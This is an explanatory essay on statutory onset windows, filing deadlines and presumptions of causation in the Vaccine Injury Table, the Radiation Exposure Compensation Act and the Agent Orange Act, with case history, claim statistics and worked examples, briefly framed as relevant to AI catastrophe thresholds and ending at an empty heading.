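# Statutory onset windows in the Vaccine Injury Table, RECA and the Agent Orange Act, and their use for AI catastrophe thresholds

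## What an onset window does and which laws use one

An onset window is the period after an exposure in which an injury must first appear for the law to presume that the exposure caused it. American compensation laws use such windows, or deliberately leave them open, to decide claims from people who fell ill after vaccination, nuclear fallout or military service. Three of these laws together show most of the possible designs: the Vaccine Injury Table, which Congress enacted in 1986; the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of 1990; and the Agent Orange Act of 1991, named after a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam.

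All three laws address a problem of proof, which is that many diseases look the same whatever caused them. A lung cancer in a former uranium miner may come from radon in the mine, from cigarettes or from neither, and a pathologist usually cannot tell which. Proof is harder still when a disease has a long latency, meaning the time between the exposure and the first sign of injury. Latency can run to decades, and by then witnesses have died and records have disappeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Affairs*, a 2014 report on disability claims, describes the same difficulty for former soldiers who fall ill long after leaving the forces and have nothing in their service records to connect the illness to their service.

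A hypothetical example shows why ordinary proof fails. Suppose one million people receive an exposure. The background rate of a disease, which is how often it occurs in people without the exposure, is two cases per million people each week. The exposure causes twelve more cases, all within six weeks. By then there are 24 patients, twelve of each kind, and no test can tell them apart. In an ordinary civil suit, a claimant must show that the exposure more likely than not caused the disease. Each of the 24 can show only a 50% chance, so on the statistics alone they all lose, including the twelve whom the exposure harmed.

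A presumption of causation changes that result by treating causation as established once the claimant shows certain facts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), in an analysis that the Congressional Research Service quotes, describes it as an inference from one fact to another: if a veteran shows that a listed disease appeared within the specified period, the VA may treat the connection with military service as established, even without medical evidence of it. The burden of proof then moves to the other side.

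The laws differ in how far the government can rebut the presumption. HHS (2019), the federal health department, explained in a proposal to revise the vaccine table that a petitioner who meets the table's terms is entitled to compensation unless the government affirmatively shows another cause. The U.S. Code's *Determination of eligibility and compensation* does not count an unknown or unexplained cause, so the government cannot defeat a claim by arguing that such illnesses sometimes occur for no known reason. Apart from an exclusion for liver cancer in people with signs of cirrhosis or hepatitis B, nothing in RECA lets the government refuse a qualifying fallout claim because something else probably caused the cancer.

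The onset window decides which of the 24 patients get the benefit of the presumption. It can have an opening edge, the earliest-onset limit, and a closing edge, the latest-onset limit. Moving either edge changes the attributable fraction, the share of the cases inside the window that the exposure caused. If E is the number of those cases, b the number of background cases per week and T the length of the window in weeks, then

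attributable fraction = E / (E + bT).

With a six-week window, the fraction is 12 / (12 + 12), or 50 percent. Extending the window to a year lowers it to 12 / (12 + 104), about 10 percent, because the extra 46 weeks add only background cases. If nine of the twelve caused cases appear within three weeks, shortening the window to three weeks raises the fraction to 9 / (9 + 6), or 60 percent, but three injured people get nothing. An earliest-onset limit can raise the fraction without excluding any caused cases. If the exposure cannot produce the disease in under a week, starting the six-week window on day eight removes only two background cases.

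### Three clocks

Compensation laws usually set three time requirements, and failing any one of them can defeat a claim. The exposure period defines which dates and places count as exposure. The onset window is the period in which the injury must appear. The filing deadline is the last date for bringing a claim. The *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (RECA), as amended by Congress in July 2025, contains all three.

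Suppose a claimant named Ruth lived in Boise, Idaho, from March 1955 to June 1957, was diagnosed with thyroid cancer in 1971, and files a claim in December 2026. She meets the exposure requirement because Idaho is an affected area under the amended act and she lived there for more than one year between January 21, 1951, and November 6, 1962. Thyroid cancer must begin at least five years after first exposure, so her onset window, counted from her arrival, opened in March 1960 and has no end date. She files before the December 31, 2027, deadline and qualifies for $100,000.

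Changing any one of three facts would defeat Ruth's claim. If she had moved to Boise in 1963, she would fail on the exposure period, whatever her illness. If her cancer had begun in 1958, she would fail on the onset window, although she lived in the right place and filed on time. If she waited until January 2028, she would miss the filing deadline, although the same claim would have succeeded a month earlier.

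The onset window and the filing deadline are the easiest time limits to confuse, because both can exclude a person whose harm appeared late. An onset window reflects a judgment about whether a disease that begins a given time after an exposure was probably caused by it. A filing deadline lets a government stop accepting new claims and decide claims while evidence survives, and has no bearing on cause.

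The onset window and the filing deadline may also start at different moments. For a vaccine injury, the onset window runs from the vaccination, but the U.S. Code gives the claimant 36 months to file from the first symptom or from a significant worsening. For a death, the family has 24 months from the death and no more than 48 months from the first symptom. A first symptom can be slight, and the person may learn only later what it meant. The Federal Circuit's *Cloer v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2012) describes such a case. Dr. Cloer, who had multiple sclerosis, filed in September 2005. The Chief Special Master, the official who heard the petition, traced the disease to a sign she had experienced in 1997 and dismissed the petition because it missed the filing deadline, not because of any onset window. The Court of Federal Claims affirmed the dismissal.

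### The three laws

Congress created the Vaccine Injury Table and the program around it after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market and raised fears of shortages. The program covers people who received a vaccine on the table. HRSA, the agency that administers it, says in *Who Can File a Petition* that the effects must have lasted more than six months, led to a hospital stay with surgery, or ended in death. A special master of the Court of Federal Claims decides the petition, with HHS as the opposing party. Successful petitioners receive their medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The award for a death is $250,000. In exchange, the U.S. Code bars most suits against vaccine makers and the people who give the injections until the claimant has gone through the program.

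RECA compensates people who fell ill after exposure to radiation from the American nuclear weapons program. The Justice Department (2026) names four groups: "downwinders", who lived where fallout from atmospheric tests landed; participants at the test sites; uranium workers; and people who lived, worked or went to school near Manhattan Project waste. The Attorney General decides claims and pays a lump sum of $25,000 to $100,000. In the act, Congress apologized to these people and found that the government had put their health at risk to serve national security. The Justice Department's guide for claimants, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014), describes the act as a non-adversarial alternative to litigation in which claimants don't have to prove causation. RECA lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025. By November 17, 2026, people had filed more than 67,000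 claims under the revived act, and the department had approved more than 14,000 and awarded over $1 billion.

The Agent Orange Act covers veterans of the Vietnam War. From 1962 to 1971 the Air Force sprayed nearly 19 million gallons of herbicides in Vietnam, at least 11 million of them Agent Orange, which contained dioxin, a toxic contaminant. Veterans began to attribute cancers and other illnesses to it in the late 1970s. For years the VA would pay only for chloracne, a skin disease, because it said the science on other illnesses was too uncertain. In 1989 a federal court held that the VA had demanded too strong a link between exposure and disease and had failed to give veterans the benefit of the doubt, and Congress passed the act two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service. The VA decides the claims and pays monthly disability compensation. The act relieves Vietnam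 veterans of having to prove that a disease came from their service and that they were exposed to enough of the chemical to cause it. The National Academies' *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008) treats these as two separate presumptions.

The three laws treat the timing of onset differently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaccine injury table*, as of August 2026, consists mostly of latest-onset limits, such as four hours for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Only seven entries also set an earliest-onset limit, and five set no interval. For fallout claims, RECA sets only earliest-onset limits. For Vietnam veterans, the Code's *Disease subject to presumptive service connection* lists fourteen diseases. Three must appear within a year of the last exposure, and the other eleven count if they appear "at any time after service", in the words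 of the Code's *Presumptive service connection for chronic, tropical, or prisoner-of-war related disease*.

| | Vaccine Injury Table | RECA (fallout claims) | Agent Orange rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure period | The vaccination itself | Usually one year in an affected area, 1951 to 1962 | Usually any service in Vietnam, January 9, 1962, to May 7, 1975 |
| Earliest-onset limit | Seven entries, from 1 to 7 days | Two years for leukemia, five for other cancers | None |
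| Latest-onset limit | Most entries, from 1 hour to 12 months | None | None for eleven diseases, one year for three |
| Filing deadline | 36 months from first symptom; separate rule for deaths | December 31, 2027 | None |

Latency explains much of this pattern. Anaphylaxis follows an injection within minutes or hours, so an attack a week later almost certainly has another cause, and a closing edge that rules it out excludes few real vaccine injuries. Radiation takes years to produce a solid tumor. A cancer in the first year after exposure was probably already growing, which justifies an opening edge, but radiation never clearly stops being a possible cause after that. The open window for Agent Orange is also partly political. Nobody knew the latencies well, and Congress had chosen to resolve doubt in the veterans' favor.

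### Veterans' presumptions since 1921

Onset windows in American law are much older than these three statutes. After the First World War, the government paid veterans only for disabilities directly related to their service. That connection became harder to show each year, especially for tuberculosis and mental illness. In August 1921 Congress therefore presumed that active pulmonary tuberculosis and "neuropsychiatric disease" came from service if they occurred within two years of discharge. A regulation soon added other chronic diseases, with a one-year window and an exception for affirmative evidence of another cause.

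The National Academies' *Summary of PDDM Legislative History*, a table of veterans' presumptions by date, shows that officials adjusted these windows for decades. A 1928 rule set a six-month window for stomach ulcers. A 1933 instruction accepted tuberculosis diagnosed in the second year after discharge, within the first six months of that year if the disease was minimal, nine if it was moderately advanced and twelve if it was far advanced. Presumably the drafters allowed more time for advanced cases because they reasoned that those cases must have started earlier. In 1978 the VA replaced these limits with a single three-year window. That window still applies, along with seven years for multiple sclerosis and one year for most other chronic diseases.

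Later laws extended the deadline for falling ill or dropped it. The Congressional Research Service writes that until the late 1970s every statutory presumption specified a time period, typically up to a year. The National Academies record an exception from 1970, when former prisoners of war could qualify for most listed diseases at any time after service. Under a 1988 law, veterans of the atomic tests qualified only if they fell ill within 40 years of exposure, or 30 for leukemia. Congress repealed the 40-year limit in 1992.

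### Rules and standards

These provisions all reflect a general choice in legal design between bright-line rules and case-by-case standards. A bright-line rule makes the outcome depend on a few facts that an official can check, such as a date, an address and a diagnosis. Under a case-by-case standard, the decision-maker considers all relevant evidence on the underlying question of whether this exposure caused this person's disease.

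Rules and standards lead to different errors. A rule compensates some people whose illness had another cause and excludes some whom the exposure did injure because their cases fall outside its limits. The overpayment can be large. The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, in a passage reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, complained that studies showing slightly higher rates of diabetes and prostate cancer after dioxin exposure had led the VA to compensate all Vietnam veterans with those diseases, even though dioxin was probably decisive in only a small percentage of cases. A standard avoids such results when the evidence is good, but when the evidence is poor, the party with the burden of proof loses, and that is ordinarily the sick person. Standards also cost more to apply, and two officials may decide the same facts differently.

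The case for a rule is therefore strongest where claims are numerous and individual evidence is weak. For measles infection in a patient with a weakened immune system, for example, the vaccine table uses an onset window in place of missing laboratory evidence. The illness must begin within twelve months if no strain has been identified, but there is no time limit if a laboratory finds the vaccine strain.

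Few laws use one method throughout. For tropical diseases, the VA accepts onset within one year of discharge, or later if standard medical treatises indicate that incubation began during service. The vaccine program combines a rule with a standard more openly. HRSA's older guide *Vaccine Injury Table* explains that a person whose injury is not on the table, or began outside its time period, may still bring an off-list claim but must prove causation with medical records or expert opinion. This second route makes the cutoff less strict for people just outside it, but brings back the slow individual inquiry that the table spares everyone else.

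Several AI laws now set catastrophe thresholds, which are the number of deaths or injuries, or the monetary damage, at which a harm counts as catastrophic. The same problem arises under these laws when the harm appears late.

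## Defining the exposure and the waiting period: the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Under RECA, people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests must show that they were in a listed place for a minimum time between listed dates and later developed a listed disease. The law accepts their presence in place of a figure for dose, the amount of radiation the body absorbed, which is where a scientist would start in determining whether fallout caused a particular cancer. Congress adopted this substitute in 1990, after people who had tried to prove their injuries in court had lost.

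### The fallout lawsuits

*Allen v. United States*, decided by the federal district court in Utah in 1984, shows how much work that proof involved. The suit began in 1979 and combined the claims of 1,192 plaintiffs who blamed fallout for cancer or leukemia in themselves or their relatives. Lawyers for both sides chose 24 typical claims for trial. The trial ran from September to December 1982, with 98 witnesses and more than 1,692 exhibits, and Judge Jenkins did not rule until May 1984. It built a common record of the history and science so later trials would not have to repeat it, but each of the other 1,168 claims still depended on one person's exposure and illness.

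The plaintiffs won nine of the 24 claims and lost 14, with one left open. The government appealed the nine and won them all. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit found the government immune, so it did not decide whether fallout had caused any of the cancers. Federal law lets people sue the government over its employees' negligence, except when the employees were performing a "discretionary function", meaning one that involves policy judgment. The court accepted that the government could probably have made better plans for monitoring fallout and warning the public, but held that the exception covered the plans however poor they were.

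The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1988, according to the Nevada federal district court's opinion in *Roberts v. United States* (1989). Uranium miners had already lost on the same ground in another appeals court, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Begay v. United States* (1985).

Even without immunity, most plaintiffs would have had trouble showing a dose, because nobody had measured it. In a concurring opinion in the Tenth Circuit case, Judge McKay listed what the trial judge had found missing from the safety program of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests. The commission monitored at random instead of person by person. It did not use thyroid or whole-body counters, and it gave film badges and pocket dosimeters, which record radiation, to only some residents. It chose not to test milk samples, to avoid worrying the public. Cows on contaminated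 pasture passed radioactive iodine into their milk, and iodine collects in the thyroid of people who drink it. *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs* (Ball, 1985) explains that such a plaintiff may be able to show only an indirect or indeterminate link, such as a statistical rise in cancers in the area.

The evidence was stronger for the exposed population as a whole. Before the trial, a federal task force had concluded unanimously that fallout raised the risk of illness for everyone exposed and "in all probability caused a small number of cases" of death or disease. According to the journalist Stranaham, the task force had been looking for a middle course between individual lawsuits and a blanket compensation program before the White House disbanded it.

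The downwinders needed a statute because the government was immune from suit, and the statute probably took the form it did because measurements of their exposure were missing. If Congress had waived immunity but still required proof of dose, most plaintiffs would have been no better off, and the government would have benefited from its own failure to measure. Congress instead made a finding about the downwinders as a group, that fallout had exposed them to radiation "that is presumed to have generated an excess of cancers" among them. The rest of the statute sets out who belongs to that group.

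### Places, dates and diseases

The table gives the current criteria for the four classes of claimant. The criteria come from the act, and the details on onsite participants come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

| Class | Places | Dates | Minimum stay or work | Earliest-onset limit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | Utah, Idaho and New Mexico; six Arizona counties; five Nevada counties and part of a sixth | January 21, 1951, to November 6, 1962 (in New Mexico, from September 24, 1944) | One year, or all of June 30 to July 31, 1962 | Two years for leukemia, five for other cancers | $100,000 |
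| Onsite participants | Test sites in Nevada, New Mexico, the Pacific and the South Atlantic; some decontamination and fallout-monitoring sites | Periods of atmospheric testing and up to six months afterwards | None, but the person must have performed a listed duty | Two years for leukemia, five for other cancers | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | Eleven western and plains states | January 1, 1942, to December 31, 1990 | One year, or a set radiation exposure for miners | None | $100,000 |
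| People near Manhattan Project waste | 40 ZIP Codes in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska | After January 1, 1949, with no end date | Two years | Two years for every listed disease | $50,000, or out-of-pocket medical costs if higher; $25,000 to survivors |

Downwinders and onsite participants share one list of diseases. It includes leukemia other than chronic lymphocytic leukemia, multiple myeloma, and lymphomas other than Hodgkin's disease. It also includes primary cancers of the esophagus, stomach, small intestine, colon, liver, gall bladder, bile ducts, pancreas, brain, thyroid, salivary gland, pharynx, lung, breast, ovary and bladder. Before 2025, downwinders received up to $50,000 and onsite participants $75,000, according to a health center's guide, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*.

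Onsite participants need no minimum stay because their duties are better evidence of exposure than a place of residence. They include soldiers, weapons-program employees and Public Health Service members who worked in the operational area around a detonation, tracked or sampled the cloud, decontaminated ships and planes, or monitored the fallout. Members of the garrison on Enewetak Atoll, a Pacific test site, qualify if they served during any of three stated periods between 1951 and 1959.

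The separate disease list for uranium workers covers lung cancer, kidney cancer, other chronic kidney disease and certain scarring and dust diseases of the lung. Eligible workers are miners, mill workers, ore transporters, core drillers and people who helped clean up the mines and mills. Only miners can qualify by measured exposure, and the threshold is 40 working level months. A working level is a concentration of radon's short-lived decay products that will release 130,000 million electron volts of alpha energy per liter of air, and a working level month is a month of workdays at that concentration. A miner who spent four months in air at ten working levels would reach 40. Only miners with less than a year underground need to show this exposure, because a full year qualifies a miner at any level of radon.

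Under the waste section, claimants count as present if they lived, worked or attended school in one of the ZIP Codes. They must have a record from the time, such as a document issued by an employer or a government, or other documentation that the Attorney General accepts. The section covers the diseases on the downwinders' list, plus bone and kidney cancer.

Presence is an imperfect measure of exposure. Nevada's atmospheric tests ran from January 27, 1951, to October 30, 1958, and then from July 7 to July 17, 1962, according to the Congressional Research Service. A person who lived in Utah only from 1959 through 1961 meets the one-year requirement, although Nevada had no atmospheric tests in those years. A person who lived in New Mexico only from 1947 to 1949 also qualifies, although the state's single atmospheric test was in July 1945. Someone who spent eleven months in southern Utah in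 1957, the year of Nevada's largest atmospheric blast, does not qualify. Before the 2025 amendments, the main period ended on October 31, 1958, the day after the last test in the series, so the older dates followed the fallout more closely.

The geographic boundaries are no more precise, since fallout crossed county lines. They are also a constant subject of lobbying. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that Guam's delegate to Congress introduced another expansion bill in August 2026.

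### How long the claimant must have waited to fall ill

The act's numerical onset limits, listed in the table above, all set a minimum time between first exposure and onset. One of the two leukemia provisions for fallout claims requires "more than" two years instead of "at least" two, a difference of a day. A uranium worker must have developed the disease after the exposure, but the act sets no minimum interval, so a miner who worked for thirteen months and was diagnosed with lung cancer six months later would qualify.

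The 1990 act also set an upper limit for leukemia, which had to begin between two and 30 years after first exposure. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Amendments of 2000 removed the upper limit and kept the two-year minimum. A person first exposed in 1951 who developed leukemia in 1985 was four years too late under the original law but has met the onset requirement since 2000. The old limit had some basis. Among survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan, the excess of leukemia appeared within a few years, peaked early and then declined. But later follow-up still found some excess more than half a century after the bombings.

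The 1990 act also contained conditions meant to screen out other causes. Thyroid cancer counted only if the first exposure came by the age of 20, and pancreatic cancer only if the patient was not a heavy smoker and drank little coffee. The 2000 amendments removed these conditions. The fallout section's definition of a "specified disease" still covers leukemia only if the first exposure came after the age of 20, but this has no practical effect because a separate leukemia provision in the same section has no age requirement. That provision was originally for people exposed before 21, so the two together covered all ages at exposure.

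In 2025 Congress put the adult condition into the waste section without the companion provision. The act therefore covers leukemia near Manhattan Project waste only for people first exposed after the age of 20. A girl who went to school for two years in one of the Missouri ZIP Codes and developed leukemia at 15 has no claim, while a teacher who started work at the same school at 25 and developed the same disease would have one. Children are generally more sensitive to radiation-induced leukemia than adults, so the exclusion looks like a drafting accident, particularly in a section that counts school attendance as exposure.

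The difference between a two-year and a five-year waiting period matters most for a solid tumor that appears early. Suppose Carl moved to southern Utah in April 1955, stayed, and developed thyroid cancer in April 1958. He was present for well over a year, but his cancer began three years after first exposure and the downwinder section requires five. RECA has no way to claim outside its listed criteria, so he receives nothing. If he had instead moved that month to a St. Louis suburb in ZIP Code 63031, he would have completed the required two-year stay in April 1957. His cancer would have begun after that and more than two years after first exposure, so he would qualify for at least $50,000.

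Nothing known about radiation explains why Carl's cancer should count in Missouri but not in Utah. The latency of a thyroid tumor may vary with the dose and the patient's age, but there is no reason to think that waste produces one faster than fallout does. If anything, the waiting period should be longer for waste, because people near a waste site usually accumulate their exposure over years. By the third year they have received only part of it, whereas a downwinder may have received most of a dose in a few days after one test.

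It is less clear which of the two numbers is wrong. For thyroid cancer, five years may be too strict. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, childhood thyroid cancers in Belarus began to rise noticeably around 1990. The World Trade Center Health Program, which treats people exposed to the dust of the 2001 attacks, uses a minimum latency of 2.5 years for thyroid cancer and four years for most other solid tumors in adults. By that standard, Carl's cancer could have come from radiation in either place. A colon cancer at two and a half years would be much harder to attribute to radiation, but it would still qualify under the waste section.

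The two-year limit also excludes almost nobody, because a claimant must be present for two years and fall ill after that. If exposure began on arrival, the limit has passed by the time the stay is complete, so the minimum stay in effect determines when the onset window opens. The five-year limit does restrict claims by downwinders, who need a stay of one year at most.

### Estimating each claimant's probability of causation

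Congress could have tied payment more closely to cause. In a 2005 review, *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program*, the National Research Council found that fallout had reached people across the country and that some places outside the listed counties had received higher doses than places inside them. It recommended basing payment on each claimant's estimated probability of causation, wherever the person had lived, rather than redrawing the boundaries.

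The estimate starts with a dose. Scientists use studies of exposed populations to work out how much that dose raises the risk of the claimant's type of cancer, taking account of factors such as sex, age at exposure and the time since. If R is the added risk as a multiple of the risk without exposure, then

probability of causation = R / (1 + R).

A dose that raises the risk by a quarter gives an attributable fraction of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 percent. The fraction reaches 50 percent when the dose doubles the risk. It is calculated as before, but for people who resemble the claimant instead of for everyone inside a window, and it still cannot show which of them radiation made ill.

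A federal program for people who worked in nuclear weapons production, created by the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act of 2000, already decides claims this way. For most cancer claims, government scientists reconstruct the worker's dose from badge readings and workplace records. The dose and the risk per unit of dose are both uncertain, so a computer repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values and produces a range of probabilities that radiation caused the cancer. The program pays if the upper 99 percent credibility limit, the value that 99 percent of the results fall below, is at least 50 percent.

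That test is very generous to claimants. If a worker's central estimate is 15 percent and the upper limit is 55 percent, the program pays, although radiation probably did not cause the cancer. Oddly, the test also favors workers with poor records, because poor records widen the range and so improve the chances of payment. A second worker with excellent records might have a central estimate of 40 percent and an upper limit of 48 percent, and would be refused despite being more than twice as likely to have a radiation-caused cancer.

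When records are too poor to reconstruct doses, the government can place a group of workers in a "special exposure cohort", whose members qualify with a listed cancer and a period of work at the site, usually 250 days. So the program that estimates individual probabilities uses presence at the site instead when it lacks dose data, and most downwinders lack such data too. Scientists can estimate doses by county from weather records and fallout measurements, but an individual's thyroid dose also depended on how much milk the person drank and where it came from, and in many families nobody who would know is still alive.

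Few fallout claims would succeed under a test of individual probability. The 2005 review concluded that in most cases fallout was unlikely to have been a substantial cause of a person's cancer. Its recommendation would have opened the program to people in every state but paid only a small share of them. In 2025 Congress instead widened the listed areas and kept presence in them as the test.

### What the cruder rule buys

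The main argument for using presence as the test is that an official can check it. The Justice Department says it relies on existing records so that it can resolve claims quickly and at little cost to either side. The act requires a decision within twelve months, not counting time spent waiting for the claimant's documents, and payment within six weeks of approval. It limits a lawyer's fee for a first claim to 2 percent of the award. These deadlines and the fee limit would be hard to keep if each claim needed a dose reconstruction and experts to dispute it.

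The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026) allows a rough test of this argument. Among decided claims filed before the 2025 amendments, the department approved 84 percent of those from downwinders, 62 percent from uranium miners and 59 percent from onsite participants. Downwinders had to prove little beyond residence and diagnosis, while miners and onsite participants needed evidence of work or participation, and some miners also needed a radiation exposure figure. The table does not give the reasons for denial, so the gap may also reflect diagnoses that were not on the list.

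| Claims under the 2025 amendments, August 28, 2026 | Filed | Approved | Denied | Pending | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | 26,531 | 3,992 | 22 | 22,517 | $399.2 million |
| Onsite participants | 204 | 70 | 20 | 114 | $7.0 million |
| People near Manhattan Project waste | 23,444 | 5,365 | 2 | 18,077 | $242.8 million |
| Uranium workers | 1,530 | 323 | 2 | 1,205 | $32.3 million |
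| Total | 51,709 | 9,750 | 46 | 41,913 | $681.2 million |

The Justice Department had denied only 46 of the almost 9,800 claims it had decided, but four-fifths of the claims were still pending, and it may have decided the easiest ones first. Its November 17 count showed that filings had grown by over 15,000 since late August and approvals by only about 4,300, so even a simple rule had not prevented a backlog. Including claims filed before the amendments, the program had approved 52,349 claims by late August and awarded about $3.4 billion since 1990.

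Because its rules are simple, the act also pays for cancers that fallout did not cause. If fallout caused one in twenty of the cancers covered, the government pays $2 million for each cancer that fallout caused. Whether this is waste depends on what the money is for. The act calls the payments partial restitution for "the burdens they have borne for the Nation as a whole", and Congress stressed in the act's findings that the government put people at risk. If the payment is for having been put at risk, a downwinder whose cancer had another cause has still received the right amount. But then people who were exposed and stayed healthy should be paid too, and there would be no reason to refuse Carl because his tumor appeared after three years instead of five. The waiting periods make sense only if Congress was also trying, within the limits of the evidence, to pay for cancers that radiation could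 have caused.

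## Choosing the listed diseases: the Agent Orange Act

From 1991 to 2015, the VA had to add a disease to the Agent Orange list whenever the credible evidence linking it to herbicides at least equaled the credible evidence against a link. Congress chose this test because nobody knew how much herbicide any particular soldier had absorbed, and because the VA had applied a far stricter one during the 1980s. There was also less evidence on herbicides than on radiation. Congress drew up RECA's list of cancers after four decades of research on survivors of the atomic bombings, but no group of similar size had known doses of dioxin.

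### The dispute over cause and effect

The Veterans Administration, as the VA was called until 1989, received its first Agent Orange claims in 1977. By October 1983, 9,170 veterans had filed claims, and the agency had denied 7,709 of them because it found no connection between the veterans' diseases and their service. Congress responded with the Dioxin Act of 1984. Until then, the agency had considered separately in each case whether dioxin could have caused the veteran's disease. The new law required it to decide by regulation which diseases it would attribute to dioxin, with advice from a committee of scientists and lay members.

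The agency published its proposal on April 22, 1985, the day the committee first met. The proposal covered only chloracne that appeared within three months of service, because the agency held that sound evidence did not support a causal link between dioxin and any other disease. One commenter urged the agency to use the risk assessment methods that other federal agencies applied to chemicals like dioxin. The agency replied in the Federal Register (1985) that risk assessment was not really different from an analysis of cause and effect. It also declined to set a numerical test, asking whether a promise to list any disease that was 10 percent more frequent in exposed veterans would force it to refuse one that was 8 or 9 percent more frequent. The committee reviewed seven studies at its second meeting and agreed that only chloracne qualified. By December 1987 the agency had denied claims from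 more than 31,000 veterans under the final regulation.

Veterans and survivors sued, and in *Nehmer v. US Veterans' Admin* (1989), Judge Thelton Henderson of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, ruled largely for them. He deferred to the committee's choice of studies, including its decision to leave out animal experiments, which members defended by citing a 500-fold variation in animals' responses to dioxin. But he held that Congress had wanted the agency to look for a statistical association, and that the agency had unlawfully demanded proof of causation. Senator Alan Simpson had told the Senate in 1984 that nobody could make an absolute determination of cause and effect, and the chairman of the House veterans' committee had warned the agency not to introduce a causal requirement.

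The agency had also accepted weaker evidence before. It presumed that heart disease in some veterans who had lost a leg came from the amputation, because a study had found more heart disease among amputees, though the study's author could not explain why. Henderson also found that the agency had failed to give veterans the benefit of the doubt. He struck down the part of the regulation that excluded other diseases and voided the denials that rested on it.

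### Association and causation

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 men who sprayed herbicides and 10,000 men of the same age who did not. Lung cancer develops in 60 of the sprayers and 40 of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5 percent of the time, so the researchers can report a statistically significant association. They cannot yet say that herbicides caused the 20 extra cancers, because the sprayers may have smoked more, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

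The experts in *Nehmer* said that before inferring a cause, a scientist would also want a strong association that recurs across studies, more disease at higher doses, and a plausible biological mechanism. One added that such proof is often unobtainable for toxic chemicals because society will not allow experiments on people. A causal standard can therefore exclude a disease that herbicides do cause if nobody has done the necessary research. Requiring only an association avoids that problem but can admit a disease that smoking or age explains.

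### What the 1991 act required

Congress wrote association into law in the *Agent Orange Act of 1991*, which itself listed three conditions: non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, most soft-tissue sarcomas (cancers of muscle, fat and connective tissue) and chloracne. To qualify, a veteran had to have served in Vietnam and be at least 10 percent disabled by the condition on the VA's scale. Chloracne also had to reach that level within a year of the veteran's last service in Vietnam, while the two cancers had no time limit. For any disease that the VA added later, the act presumed that the veteran had been exposed, unless affirmative evidence showed otherwise. Amendment notes in the US Code's *38 U.S.C. § 1116* (2017) show that Congress widened this presumption of exposure in 2001 to include veterans with claims for unlisted diseases, who no longer have to prove exposure.

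The act presumes the same exposure for everyone who served in Vietnam, whether an office clerk who spent a week in Saigon or a mechanic who cleaned the spray tanks. Sailors could therefore receive the presumption only if their service counted as service in Vietnam. The VA required a veteran to have set foot on land or served on the inland waterways, and the Federal Circuit upheld that rule against Jonathan Haas, a sailor with diabetes whose ship had stayed offshore. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Exposed to Agent Orange*, the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academy of Sciences, studied the question in 2011 and could not determine whether sailors like Haas had been exposed. Congress ended the dispute in 2019 by extending the presumption to veterans who served on ships within about 12 nautical miles of the coast.

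The act set up recurring scientific reviews to extend the list. The VA was to engage the Academy, which is independent of the government, to report within 18 months and then at least every two years. For each suspected disease, the Academy had to determine, as far as the data allowed, whether the disease was statistically associated with exposure, how much the risk had risen among exposed veterans, and whether there was a plausible mechanism or other evidence of a causal link. The Secretary of Veterans Affairs then had 60 days to decide whether to list the disease, 60 more to propose a regulation and 90 more to make it final. A Secretary who decided against listing a disease had to publish the scientific reasons.

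The Secretary had to list a disease if there was a "positive association", which the act defines as one where the credible evidence for it "is equal to or outweighs" the credible evidence against it. This definition made listing easier because it required association rather than causation and, unlike the standard in an ordinary civil suit, could be met when the evidence was evenly balanced.

### The Academy's four categories

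For its first report, in July 1993, the Academy's committee reviewed about 6,420 abstracts and 230 epidemiologic studies and sorted diseases into four categories by the strength of the evidence. Later committees kept these categories.

| Category | Meaning | Examples from 1993 | The VA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence of an association | Studies show an association, and chance, bias and confounding are unlikely to explain it | Chloracne, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, soft-tissue sarcoma, Hodgkin's disease, porphyria cutanea tarda (a liver-enzyme disorder that blisters the skin) | All five on the list by February 1994 |
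| Limited or suggestive evidence of an association | Studies suggest an association, but chance, bias or confounding could explain it | Multiple myeloma, respiratory cancers, prostate cancer | Listed the first two in 1994 and prostate cancer in 1996 |
| Inadequate or insufficient evidence | Studies are too weak or inconsistent to settle the matter | Peripheral neuropathy (damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord) | Refused in 1994 |
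| Limited or suggestive evidence of no association | Several adequate studies agree in finding no association | Bladder cancer, brain tumors | Refused in 1994 |

Most of the disputed decisions involved diseases in the limited-or-suggestive category. The Academy judged whether other explanations for an association could be ruled out, while the act's test compared the credible evidence on each side. If many weak studies supported an association and few contradicted it, the disease could fail the Academy's test for sufficient evidence and still pass the act's.

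Prostate cancer shows how much this left to the Secretary. The Academy put it in the limited-or-suggestive category in both 1993 and 1996, yet the VA refused to list it after the first report and listed it after the second. The VA gave its reasons in *Diseases Associated With Exposure to Certain Herbicide Agents* (1996). A new study had found slightly raised death rates from prostate cancer among farmers in 22 of 23 states. Dutch herbicide workers had died of it at 2.6 times the expected rate, but there were so few deaths that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 7.7. Canadian researchers had reanalyzed their data and confirmed that farmers' risk rose with exposure, but a study of Finnish herbicide workers found no increase. The act allowed the VA to list the disease even though this evidence was not decisive.

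### Diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure

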